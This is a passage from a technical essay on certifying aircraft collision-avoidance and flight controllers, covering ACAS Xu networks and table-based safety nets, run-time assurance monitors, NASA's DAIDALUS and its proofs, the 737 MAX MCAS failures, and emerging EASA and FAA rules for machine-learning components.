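The agreement also covers only the best advisory. These networks no longer produce the scores that ACAS Xu needs when an intruder's position is uncertain or there are several intruders. A safety net for the full system would have to specify how closely the scores must match, which is a harder standard to meet than picking the right advisory from five.

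Scale is another obstacle. HorizontalCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from zero to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similarly fine grid over the full range would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, instead of 53,792. If the networks still got 99.65% of these states right, each store would need about 4 million entries. At 21 bytes per entry (four for each of five inputs and one for the advisory), 40 such stores would take about 3.5 GB, more than the 2.4 GB table that the first networks replaced. Christensen and colleagues also warn that a production version would be considerably larger than their demonstration.

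### Errors in the table

A safety net preserves any mistake in the table. If the turn in the ten-cell example should begin at 5, the table and the network are both wrong there, but the developer stores nothing because they agree. If a better network advised a turn at 5, the developer would record a mismatch and store the table's "no turn" to overrule the network.

Boniol and colleagues found that this could happen with ACAS Xu. They checked the ten *Reluplex* properties against the five tables, one for each previous advisory, and four of the properties failed on at least two tables. Two of the four concern scores, which the decision diagrams do not store, so it is unclear how the check treated them. The other two concern advisories alone:

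| Property | Tables that violate it, by previous advisory |
|---|---|
| 5: if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | weak right, strong right |
| 7: if vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | weak left, weak right |

The team looked up each counterexample in the original tables and confirmed that the violation was real. The table did satisfy property 8, which one of the networks had violated, so a safety net would correct that network. But if a network obeyed property 5 in a state where the table did not, the safety net would replace the network's advice with the table's.

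These violations do not prove that the tables are unsafe. The researchers who tested the networks wrote the properties, and one had already turned out to be too strict. For each violation, someone still has to decide whether to change the table or the property. Boniol and colleagues ask which of the two should count as the ground truth, and exact agreement with the table cannot settle that question. Damour and colleagues planned to compare the network-based system with the real tables in simulated encounters, because they doubted that matching standardised data would be enough.

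### Approving a monitor instead of the network

A safety net needs a complete table of right answers, which most control tasks do not have, so run-time assurance is more general. While the aircraft operates, a monitor checks for danger and switches to a backup controller when the main controller behaves unsafely. The monitor and backup are simple enough to approve by ordinary means, so the main controller can be a neural network or anything else that the developer cannot certify. The standards body ASTM International describes the method in F3269, first published in 2017. The current edition, ASTM (2021), presents it as an alternative or an addition to assurance at design time.

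*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains how the parts fit together. An input manager checks incoming data before the approved parts use it. The safety monitor observes the aircraft, the unapproved controller or both. When a measurement crosses a set threshold, the monitor triggers a switch that disconnects the unapproved controller and connects the backup, which the standard calls the recovery function. One aim is to let the developer update the unapproved controller with as little new certification work as possible.

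The monitor, switch and backup must still meet the assurance level that the main controller would have needed, which is level A if a failure of the network could be catastrophic. For every condition in which the network may operate, the developer must also show that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and that a backup can then keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must build it or prohibit operation in that condition.

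Suppose an aircraft is descending at 300 feet per second, the monitor takes half a second to react and the pull-up needs another 500 feet. The monitor's threshold must then be at least 650 feet. If it is 600 feet, the aircraft hits the ground even though the monitor, switch and backup all work as designed. A threshold of 3,000 feet would prevent the crash but also interrupt ordinary low flying.

The US Air Force has used this kind of protection on F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has lost consciousness. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, lists two requirements that match the two sides of the threshold problem: the system must prevent ground collisions, and it should activate only when it has to. The Air Force Research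 Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

ASTM includes ground collision avoidance as a worked example in an appendix to F3269, alongside a machine-learning autopilot. Auto GCAS is good evidence that a monitor with automatic recovery can work in service. But it usually protects against a human pilot's mistakes, so its record does not show that an authority would accept a neural network in the pilot's place. The ground also stays still, whereas a monitor for mid-air collisions has to predict what another aircraft will do.

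*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes such a monitor, which Collins Aerospace built for a demonstration with a test aircraft. A neural network and a conventional backup each proposed an avoidance plan. The run-time assurance software predicted the intruder's path and the aircraft's own path under each plan, then selected one. The scenarios included a moving storm and a network with deliberate defects. With this monitor, the developer must also justify the predictions, including their assumptions about how an intruder can move. Such assumptions also limited the closed-loop proofs for the ACAS Xu networks.

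The monitor in a safety net only has to look up whether the current grid point is in the store, because the developer has settled every answer before the flight. Without the table, a run-time monitor for ACAS Xu would have to determine whether an advisory was dangerous, which is much of the original collision-avoidance problem. The developer could use the full table as the approved backup, but then the table would have to fit on the aircraft's computer, and there would be little reason to add the network. Cofer places ACAS Xu among the applications where machine learning is not necessary and only saves memory or computing time.

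## Two readable flight controllers: DAIDALUS and MCAS

NASA's DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) does a job similar to that of ACAS Xu, steering aircraft away from each other, but it uses geometric formulas instead of a neural network or a large table. Engineers wrote the formulas, so DAIDALUS is not a generated transparent controller, but it shows what reviewers can do with logic they can read. MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX, had even shorter logic, yet it passed approval and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

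### A formula for "too close"

A pilot on board looks out of the window to stay "well clear" of other traffic. A remote pilot can't, so a detect-and-avoid system needs a definition that a computer can calculate. Davies and Wu (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of ACAS-Xu and DAIDALUS Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, give the definition from DO-365, RTCA's standard for such systems. Two aircraft are no longer well clear when three quantities are all below their limits:

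- the current difference in altitude (limit 450 feet);
- the predicted miss distance, which is how close the aircraft will come horizontally if both keep their present speed and direction (limit 4,000 feet);
- "modified tau", an estimate of the time left (limit 35 seconds).

The formula for modified tau is

τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c),

where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c is the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and D is the radius of a protected disk around the aircraft, also 4,000 feet. Inside the disk, τ is zero.

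Suppose a drone flies east at 200 feet per second. An intruder 20,000 feet ahead flies west at 300 feet per second, on a path 3,000 feet to the north and 300 feet higher.

| | Now | Five seconds later | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | 300 ft | 300 ft | 450 ft |
| Predicted miss distance | 3,000 ft | 3,000 ft | 4,000 ft |
| Distance r | 20,224 ft | 17,755 ft | – |
| Closing speed c | 494.5 ft/s | 492.8 ft/s | – |
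| Modified tau | 39.3 s | 34.2 s | 35 s |
| Well clear? | yes | no | |

The aircraft are still more than three miles apart when they lose well clear. DO-365 requires alerts before that happens. On average, a "corrective" alert must come 55 seconds before the loss, which leaves time to talk to air traffic control, and a "warning" alert must come 25 seconds before.

DAIDALUS repeats this calculation for possible turns, climbs and changes of speed. It then shows the pilot "bands", ranges of manoeuvres that would lose well clear. If the drone in the example could turn instantly, the band of headings would run from about 51 degrees left to 7 degrees right, so a right turn of 8 degrees would be enough. A reviewer can check that answer with a calculator and trace it to the 4,000-foot limit, which nobody can do with a score from the ACAS Xu table.

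NASA describes DAIDALUS as a reference implementation of DO-365 and its revision, DO-365A. The standard includes it in an appendix. Manufacturers may use a different algorithm, because the standard specifies when alerts must come but not how to calculate them.

### What the PVS proofs cover

NASA also wrote the algorithms in the language of PVS (Prototype Verification System), a theorem prover in which a person guides each proof and the program checks it. Unlike the proofs about the ACAS Xu networks, the PVS proofs cover a whole family of well-clear definitions. Dutle (2024) and an earlier NASA presentation explain what the main properties mean for the pilot:

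| Property | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | Both aircraft reach the same verdict on whether they are well clear |
| Local convexity | If neither aircraft manoeuvres, an alert does not disappear and return |
| Convergence | If neither aircraft manoeuvres, an alert does not end before the closest approach |
| Extensibility | Alerts become more severe in order, without skipping back |

According to the NASA presentation, such properties helped eliminate two of three proposed definitions of "well clear". The proofs therefore tested the requirement itself, which is assumed to be correct in most of the evidence under DO-178C.

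*Formal Analysis of Extended Well-Clear Boundaries for Unmanned Aircraft* (Muñoz and Narkawicz, 2016) explained and corrected unexpected alerting behaviour, and the US standards organisation adopted its recommendation. Davies and Wu cite this work for the rule that D must equal the limit on miss distance. To see why, suppose D were only 2,000 feet and an intruder were closing at 150 feet per second on a path 3,000 feet to one side. Modified tau would fall to 35 seconds when the intruder was 4,000 feet ahead, but rise above 35 again at 1,250 feet. The system would then declare the aircraft well clear eight seconds before they were closest.

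These proofs apply to the formulas in PVS, not to the Java and C++ programs, which programmers translated from PVS by hand. *The MINERVA Software Development Process* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, 2018) describes how NASA checks such translations. Engineers run the PVS version and the program on the same test cases and compare the answers.

Their worked example is PolyCARP, a related NASA package that checks whether a drone is inside a permitted area. The team tested it on 500 polygons with 200 points each and found four bugs. Two loops stopped one item too early, one function returned the wrong variable, and one condition was always true because it compared a direction with itself. Anyone who looks closely at the faulty lines can see the mistakes, and each was in a short program based on a proved algorithm, but the team found them through the comparison. Narkawicz and colleagues acknowledge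 that such testing increases confidence without guaranteeing that the code is correct.

The PVS proofs also leave out rounding, as the network proofs did, because PVS treats numbers as exact. *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, by Bernardes Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues, accounts for rounding in the part of DAIDALUS that decides whether aircraft are well clear. They used a tool to generate C code from the PVS formulas, together with proofs of how large the rounding error can be. The formula for modified tau, for instance, applies only if the aircraft are converging, which the program determines from the sign of a number. If that number is so close to zero that rounding could have changed its sign, the generated code returns a warning instead of an answer. The work still took expertise, because the team had to simplify the PVS formulas, split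 them into six cases, prove the result equivalent to the original, and write the top-level function by hand.

### DAIDALUS and ACAS Xu in the same encounters

Davies and Wu compared DAIDALUS with a development version of the table-based ACAS Xu, using seven of the 250 encounters that test crews flew in 2017. ACAS Xu ran during the flights, and DAIDALUS processed the recorded data afterwards. ACAS Xu gave its first alert three seconds earlier on average, but DAIDALUS gave its more urgent alert 10 to 15 seconds earlier, as expected, because it protects a much larger space than the near mid-air collision zone. When ACAS Xu gave the pilot a heading to fly, it was consistent with DAIDALUS's guidance 87% of the time.

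Both systems also misbehaved. In all six encounters designed to test staying well clear, DAIDALUS temporarily dropped its guidance and lowered its alert level. The drone flew 300 feet above the intruder, and noise in the data sometimes made the intruder appear to descend. An apparent descent of 5 feet per second adds 150 feet in half a minute, which brings the predicted separation to the 450-foot limit. The proof that alerts don't disappear and return still holds, but it assumes steady flight, and the noisy measurements described a slightly different flight path each second. ACAS Xu, which weighs several possible positions for each aircraft, kept its guidance throughout.

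ACAS Xu had other problems. In one encounter it recommended a turn of 20 degrees left, towards the side on which the intruder would pass, then increased it to 42 degrees before reversing to 48 degrees right. In several others it left the pilot without a recommended manoeuvre for a time, in one case for about 15 seconds.

Davies and Wu could explain the DAIDALUS fault from its straight-line projection and the 450-foot limit. When they replaced the noisy data with the intruder's GPS log, the alerts stayed on. For the ACAS Xu reversal, they could only hypothesize that left and right had scored almost equally at first, and they recommended further analysis. This suggests that readable logic is easier to diagnose, although they could also rerun DAIDALUS at will and had only recorded output from ACAS Xu. NASA has since given DAIDALUS a way to allow for uncertain measurements, which Narkawicz, Muñoz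 and Dutle describe in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*.

*Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023), a later study from Boeing, simulated 122,416 arrangements of four aircraft and followed the aircraft until they had returned to their routes after the avoidance manoeuvre. The researchers did not have ACAS Xu itself, so they used ACAS sXu, a version for small drones that uses different tables. In half of the runs reported below, each aircraft had a priority and ignored alerts about aircraft ranked below it.

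| System | Separation limit | Priorities | Extra fuel | Runs with aircraft closer than 2,000 ft | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIDALUS | 4,000 ft | no | 9.71% | 0.0065% | 1.6% |
| ACAS sXu | 2,000 ft | no | 20.7% | 4.1% | 0.16% |
| DAIDALUS | 2,000 ft | yes | 1.3% | 11% | 0% |
| ACAS sXu | 2,000 ft | yes | 10.9% | 20% | 0.0018% |

With equal distance limits, the two systems differ in safety by less than a factor of two. DAIDALUS looks hundreds of times safer in the first two rows, where it was protecting twice the distance. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues call the comparison "just notional" because the systems have dozens of other settings that don't correspond.

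The timeouts are a closed-loop failure that the DAIDALUS proofs do not rule out. Each aircraft decides independently how to return to its route. The return can bring it into conflict again, and this cycle can repeat until one aircraft runs short of energy. DO-365 sets requirements for the avoidance manoeuvre but not for the return.

### Readable formulas that check a table

Readable logic can also help get an unreadable controller approved. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) derived formulas for when an advisory is safe and used them to check the ACAS Xa table. They worked with the system's developers.

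ACAS Xa gives vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". Suppose the pilot responds immediately and reaches the advised rate before the intruder arrives. The advice is then safe if

h < v × (r − 500) / c − (v − v₀)² / (2a) − 100.

Here h is the intruder's height above the aircraft, r is the horizontal distance between them in feet, and c is their closing speed. The aircraft's current climb rate is v₀, the advised rate is v, and a is the pilot's acceleration toward the advised rate, which Jeannin and colleagues set at a quarter of gravity. The first term is the height the aircraft would gain at the full advised rate before the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally. The second term subtracts the height lost while the aircraft builds up to that rate, and the third is the 100 feet of vertical separation that must remain.

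When two aircraft at the same altitude close at 800 feet per second, the advice to climb is safe if the intruder is more than about 4,900 feet away. Jeannin and colleagues also allow for a pilot who takes five seconds to respond and, in the worst case, pushes the aircraft downwards in the meantime. The same advice is then safe only beyond about 24,300 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that no near mid-air collision can occur as long as every advisory satisfies the formula. The proof assumes perfect measurements, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that does not turn.

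They then compared the formulas with the table, which has two linked parts of 698,819 and 38,053,125 grid points. With some exceptions, the comparison covered every grid point. They found parts of the table that are provably safe and counterexamples in which following the table's advice could lead to a near mid-air collision. They reported these results to the developers.

The formulas reject any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, even if ACAS X would have strengthened or reversed it in time, so a counterexample does not prove that the aircraft would collide. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore gives a fuller account that also considers later advisories. The comparison examined only grid points, so a safe verdict does not cover the states between them, where ACAS Xa interpolates.

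The formulas do not depend on how the table was made, so they remain valid when developers revise it. Jeannin and colleagues suggest using the same approach for systems based on machine learning. A developer could then keep a neural controller and give the authority a short, proved definition of acceptable advice to check the controller against.

### What approval missed in MCAS

MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the 737 MAX's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. It did so by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. AirInsight quotes the conclusions of the Indonesian investigation into the first crash. MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying manually, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was high, and its command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. In simplified form, the logic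 was:

`if not autopilot and flaps_up and aoa > limit: nose_down()`

Four tests would achieve MC/DC, and a reviewer could trace every condition in minutes.

The value `aoa` came from one sensor. The aircraft had two flight control computers, each with a sensor on its own side, but Code7700, a website for pilots, explains that the computers took turns and that neither could use the other's reading. On the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in October 2018, a replacement sensor was miscalibrated by 21 degrees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

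Suppose the limit was 12 degrees (an invented figure) and the true angle was 3. The software received a reading of 24 and pushed the nose down, as required. It would pass every test of that requirement. A formal proof that MCAS always acts when the reading exceeds the limit would also succeed, but it would not protect the passengers.

In its hazard analysis, Boeing had considered that MCAS might move the stabiliser when it shouldn't, but rated the effect in normal flight as only "Major", which did not require a more rigorous analysis of the failure. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer. The investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew were incorrect and, combined with repeated activations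 of MCAS, did not fit the "Major" rating.

Limiting each MCAS command did not limit the total stabiliser movement over a flight, because MCAS could reset and push the nose down again. If the pilots reversed only 1 degree of each 2.5-degree movement, three activations would leave the stabiliser 4.5 degrees from where it started.

The pilots also had to diagnose a function they did not know existed. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) reports that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS. The same sensor fault had triggered MCAS on the aircraft's previous flight, a day earlier. That crew survived, apparently with crucial help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

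The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to an international panel the agency commissioned (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). According to Reuters, the panel also found that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The panel's findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

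These findings concern the requirements, the hazard rating and the assumptions about pilots. In the dispute over Toyota's throttle software, by contrast, experts criticised the code itself. Inspecting the MCAS code would not have shown that one sensor was too few or that three seconds was too short. DAIDALUS similarly depends on the surrounding software to filter and combine sensor data, according to NASA's documentation.

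### Whether readable logic helped to correct MCAS

Defenders of readable controllers can reply that the simplicity of MCAS helped after the crashes. Anyone who knew its few conditions could work out why a false reading produced nose-down commands. The first safety issues listed in the FAA's review of the redesigned aircraft are MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands. Each can be described in a sentence, and so can the main correction. World of Aviation reported that Boeing said MCAS would compare both sensors.

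The evidence supports only part of this reply. Short logic made the failure easy to explain, but investigators also had to look outside the code to find the miscalibrated sensor, the mistaken hazard rating and the gaps in what Boeing had told pilots and regulators. The correction did not depend on readable logic either. Engineers could compare two sensors before passing a value to a neural controller, or limit its repeated commands with an ordinary rule, much as Julian and Kochenderfer limited reversals outside their networks. Even a failure that is easy to explain must be corrected in time, and the second crash, in Ethiopia, came less than five months after the first, before the corrected software was in service.

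## Aviation rules being written for learned components

The approval rules behind DAIDALUS and MCAS depend on a reviewer being able to read the logic and trace it to requirements. Aviation authorities and standards bodies are now writing further rules for components whose behaviour comes from training. These rules replace some of the reading with evidence about the data, the training and the finished network.

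### What the old standards lacked

SAE International, a US standards body, runs a committee called G-34, and EUROCAE runs its partner group, WG-114. Their first report, a "statement of concerns", compared the aviation standards for systems, software and hardware with the way engineers develop machine learning, listed the gaps, and outlined what a new standard would need to add. The ELISA project, which promotes Linux for safety-critical systems, dates the report to 2021 (ELISA, 2026), while EUROCAE's page on the group, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives 31 December 2020.

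The runway-sign team ran into the main gap at level C. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that breaking requirements into smaller ones may not fully describe how a trained system behaves. EASA's 2024 concept paper also lists the quality of the training data, the risk of unintended behaviour and the limits on how well people can understand a large model.

WG-114 describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which fits training better than operation. Training the same design twice can produce different weights, but a frozen network normally gives the same answer to the same input on the same computer. The difficulty is predicting its answer to an untested input.

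The new standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard on developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. Earlier target dates have passed without publication. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft on 2 October 2026, with a target date of 31 December.

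Three supporting reports are planned for June 2027. One examines what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. This gap matters because a neural controller trained only on rewards has no table of correct answers like the one used to train the ACAS Xu networks.

### From concept paper to binding rule

EASA has so far set out its approach in non-binding concept papers. But it wrote in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying the first two through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product.

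The binding rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with general requirements for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers "data-driven" AI, meaning machine learning, in systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal, which the agency had planned for 2026 and Ryan still described as a future step, will connect the general requirements to the rules for each area of aviation.

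On 3 June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the rulemaking started from the previous issue, so no rule has yet been proposed for these three additions.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is part of the reason for the rulemaking. Its requirements for high-risk systems cover matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 108 of the Act amends the main aviation regulation so that these requirements apply to aircraft through aviation's own rules rather than directly. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act.

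Machinery has recently moved to a similar arrangement. Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that a May 2026 reform took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules and gave the European Commission until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. They object that manufacturers will meanwhile rely on standards, which cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Aviation has stronger safeguards in the interim because an aircraft maker still needs the agency's approval for each design.

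### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs up through the tests. EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. The first V covers the data and training, and the second covers the software that runs on the aircraft. The table compares the main steps with the runway-sign project, although that team worked to DO-178C.

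| Step | What the developer must do | The runway-sign project |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Define the conditions in which the system must work | Signs less than 75 metres away |
| Data requirements | Collect and check examples that represent those conditions | Images at 10 to 16 metres |
| Training | Choose a design, train it and record how | YOLOv2, trained on simulator images |
| Verification of the trained model | Test it on separate data and check its robustness | Above 99% on simulated and real images |
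| Verification of the implemented model | Show that the aircraft's version still meets the requirements | Tests on a PC only |

The developer defines the operating domain twice, once for the whole system and once in more detail for the learned component. The more detailed definition, called the operational design domain, also determines which data the developer selects and collects (Werner, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*). An assessor following this process would compare the first two rows and find that most of the required distances have no images.

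*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The proxy is weaker than traceability itself, because a reviewer can establish only that an input fell within the declared conditions and that the tests represented those conditions. This gives a reason to expect the right answer but doesn't explain the answer the network gave.

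The last step is separate because converting a network to run on an aircraft computer can change its arithmetic. One way to carry out this step is to use the error budget that Valot and colleagues proposed for the helicopter networks.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls this evidence about data, training and the trained model "learning assurance". When the agency introduced the idea, Aviation Today (2021) quoted its view that the main challenge was to guarantee that a system trained on samples would also perform adequately on unseen data, an ability engineers call generalisation.

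According to Christensen and colleagues, the objectives now include measurable limits on generalisation error, tests against a formal specification, and evidence that the model stays stable and robust throughout its operating domain. This domain includes edge cases, where one condition is at the limit of its range, and corner cases, where several are.

A simple limit comes from testing on n independent inputs that the developer did not use in training. If the network gets a fraction e of them wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is no higher than

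e + √(ln 20 / 2n).

| Test inputs | Margin to add to the measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 8.7 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 percentage points |

Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many inputs. If the network makes no mistakes, a sharper formula gives a limit of about 3/n. Both formulas assume that each kind of input appears in the test as often as it would in service. Testing a network on a million images taken in clear weather provides little evidence of how it will perform in fog, which is why EASA strongly emphasizes representative data.

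Limits on the true error rate are much looser when they are based only on the training data. A classical formula calculates the limit from the number of training examples and the model's capacity to fit arbitrary patterns. With a million examples and a capacity of 13,000, roughly the number of parameters in one of the small ACAS Xu networks, the formula allows a true error rate up to 28 percentage points above the training error rate. In practice, the useful figures come from separate test data.

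### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA divides explainability by audience. Development explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need technical detail about how a system reached its results. Operational explainability is for pilots and other users, who need the right amount of information at the right moment. EASA's 2024 concept paper puts the first under AI assurance and the second under human factors, so a developer has to meet the requirements for each separately.

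A readable controller mainly helps with the first. Davies and Wu could trace the DAIDALUS fault to a 450-foot limit, but they had only a hypothesis about the ACAS Xu reversal. A pilot with 25 seconds to avoid another aircraft, however, has no time to read formulas. The bands that DAIDALUS displays are more useful to the pilot, and a developer could generate similar bands from an unreadable controller by testing each possible heading.

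MCAS failed on the operational side, since the pilots did not know that it existed.

Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI is a recent attempt at operational explanation. It organises information for the crew, compares options and shows uncertainty. Ryan reports that it was one of ten finalists from 50 submissions in a competition at EASA's conference in September 2026. The company says the crew can trace the software's reasoning and that the pilot still makes the decision. Such explanations could help a pilot notice bad advice, but the developer still needs other evidence that the advice is usually good.

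### Levels of automation and excluded uses

Proposed Issue 03 classifies AI systems by how much authority people give them. The illustrative examples below are based on the systems described earlier.

| AI level | Role | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without contact with a user | Cleaning up sensor data |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Reading out a runway sign |
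| 1B | Helps a person to decide | Advising a turn |
| 2A, 2B | Acts automatically, while a person keeps full control; in 2B they share a goal | Braking that the pilot can cancel |
| 3A | Has full authority, but alerts a person who can step in | Taxiing under remote supervision |
| 3B | Has full authority, with no person involved | A drone that avoids traffic alone |

The AI level is separate from the assurance level, which depends on how much harm a failure could cause. ACAS Xa only advises the pilot, yet its software must meet level B.

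At level 3A, a remote person intervenes when the system raises an alert. The agency also describes "delegated" oversight, in which an independent system monitors in place of a human. This resembles the run-time monitors in ASTM F3269, and a developer would likewise have to show that the monitor detects danger in time.

EASA excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any task, which it considers impossible to certify at present. It also bars safety-related systems from learning in service, so developers have to retrain them on the ground and put each update through a controlled change process. The agency says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it will initially limit how critical an AI system may be. Developers may use off-the-shelf models, including large language models, only within strict limits on criticality.

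Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that the agency does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any 3B system before 2050.

Under the proposed issue, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set minimum. This would let useful systems enter service sooner, but developers would do less rigorous work because of a benefit that is difficult to measure. An overall benefit can also hide new dangers, such as the tail-chase that Bak and Tran found.

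### Where readable rules fit

EASA requires assurance for AI even when people can read its rules. Proposed Issue 03 adds logic- and knowledge-based AI, also called symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from a stored set of facts and rules. Developers must show that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative, much as they must for training data. This category does not include traditional programs, in which engineers write every rule into the code and can trace each one.

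Readable rules get the extra scrutiny because they can combine in unexpected ways. Suppose one rule tells the crew to land at the nearest runway if fuel is low, and another tells them to divert if that runway is icy. Each is sensible, but if both conditions hold, the advice depends on how the reasoning program settles the conflict. Thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations, so reading every rule would not reveal every conclusion.

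EASA observed in the 2024 paper that some applicants were moving towards knowledge-based approaches because of aviation's strict safety standards. These applicants still seem to expect an advantage from such approaches.

A generated transparent controller is harder to classify. EASA adopts the AI Act's definition, under which an AI system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A fixed program of a hundred lines does not do this in flight, and a frozen network does not obviously do it either. The Act's twelfth recital also counts inference that takes place while developers build the system. It excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons", which suggests that it matters whether people wrote all the rules themselves.

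EASA's list of methods supports the same conclusion. The list, which appears in slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, includes inductive logic programming and search under logic- and knowledge-based AI. In inductive logic programming, a computer derives readable rules from examples. The likely categories in this table are inferences from the definitions, and EASA could decide otherwise.

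| Controller | Who or what produced the rules | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| DAIDALUS | Engineers | Ordinary software |
| Expert system that combines rules in flight | Engineers, with further conclusions drawn in flight | Assurance for knowledge-based AI |
| Decision tree fitted to flight data | A training algorithm | Learning assurance |
| Short program from a language model, which engineers review and trace | A language model | Unclear |

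The last row matters most for generated controllers. The developer of such a controller could argue that the language model was only a development tool and that the finished program should go through DO-178C like any other code. An assessor could reply that no person defined the rules. If the assessor prevailed, the developer would have to supply evidence about data or knowledge. It is hard to see what that evidence would add when reviewers can read the program. But evidence about how a decision tree was fitted would be useful if the tree were as large as those in the ACAS Xu study, because no reviewer could judge it by reading.

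### The FAA and the overarching properties

In 2024 the FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* rather than a detailed list of objectives. The roadmap distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing in service. The agency plans to proceed in small steps, starting with lower-risk uses, and to rely on industry standards where it can.

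It has also supported research on the "overarching properties" of intent, correctness and innocuity. An applicant would argue directly that a system has these properties instead of meeting dozens of separate objectives.

| Property | What the applicant must show | Question for a network that copies the ACAS Xu table |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people want | Does the table give good advice? |
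| Correctness | The product follows the defined behaviour in foreseeable conditions | Does the network match the table? |
| Innocuity | Parts that the defined behaviour doesn't require have no unacceptable effect | Could the network do anything harmful that the table never specified? |

Innocuity is easier for neural networks to meet than requirement traceability, because it allows an unexplained part to remain if that part does no harm. The applicant still has to prove that the part is harmless, which was the hard part of the case that Paul and colleagues built for their runway-alignment system.

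An argument for intent would have had to address the right question about MCAS, because the defined behaviour itself was unsafe. But an applicant who was wrong about how pilots respond could get that argument wrong too, and the authority would have to notice the error.

### Whether other evidence can replace inspection

EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system and aims for bounded, managed uncertainty instead. Supporters can argue that reading a network's weights would tell an assessor almost nothing, so requiring it would either exclude every network or produce paperwork without much safety, as statement coverage does when a network's code is only a few loops. Tests on representative data at least measure what the system does.

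The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, disagrees. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions, and that AI should meet the same standards as any other system. Applied strictly, this position would also cast doubt on ACAS Xa, which European rules already allow on large aeroplanes, because its table of scores is hardly easier to understand.

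Christensen and colleagues object more specifically that statistical testing alone is not enough, because no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour across a very large range of inputs. Testing is least practical at level A. For large aeroplanes, authorities expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n formula, a developer would need three billion hours without a failure to support that rate with 95% confidence, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

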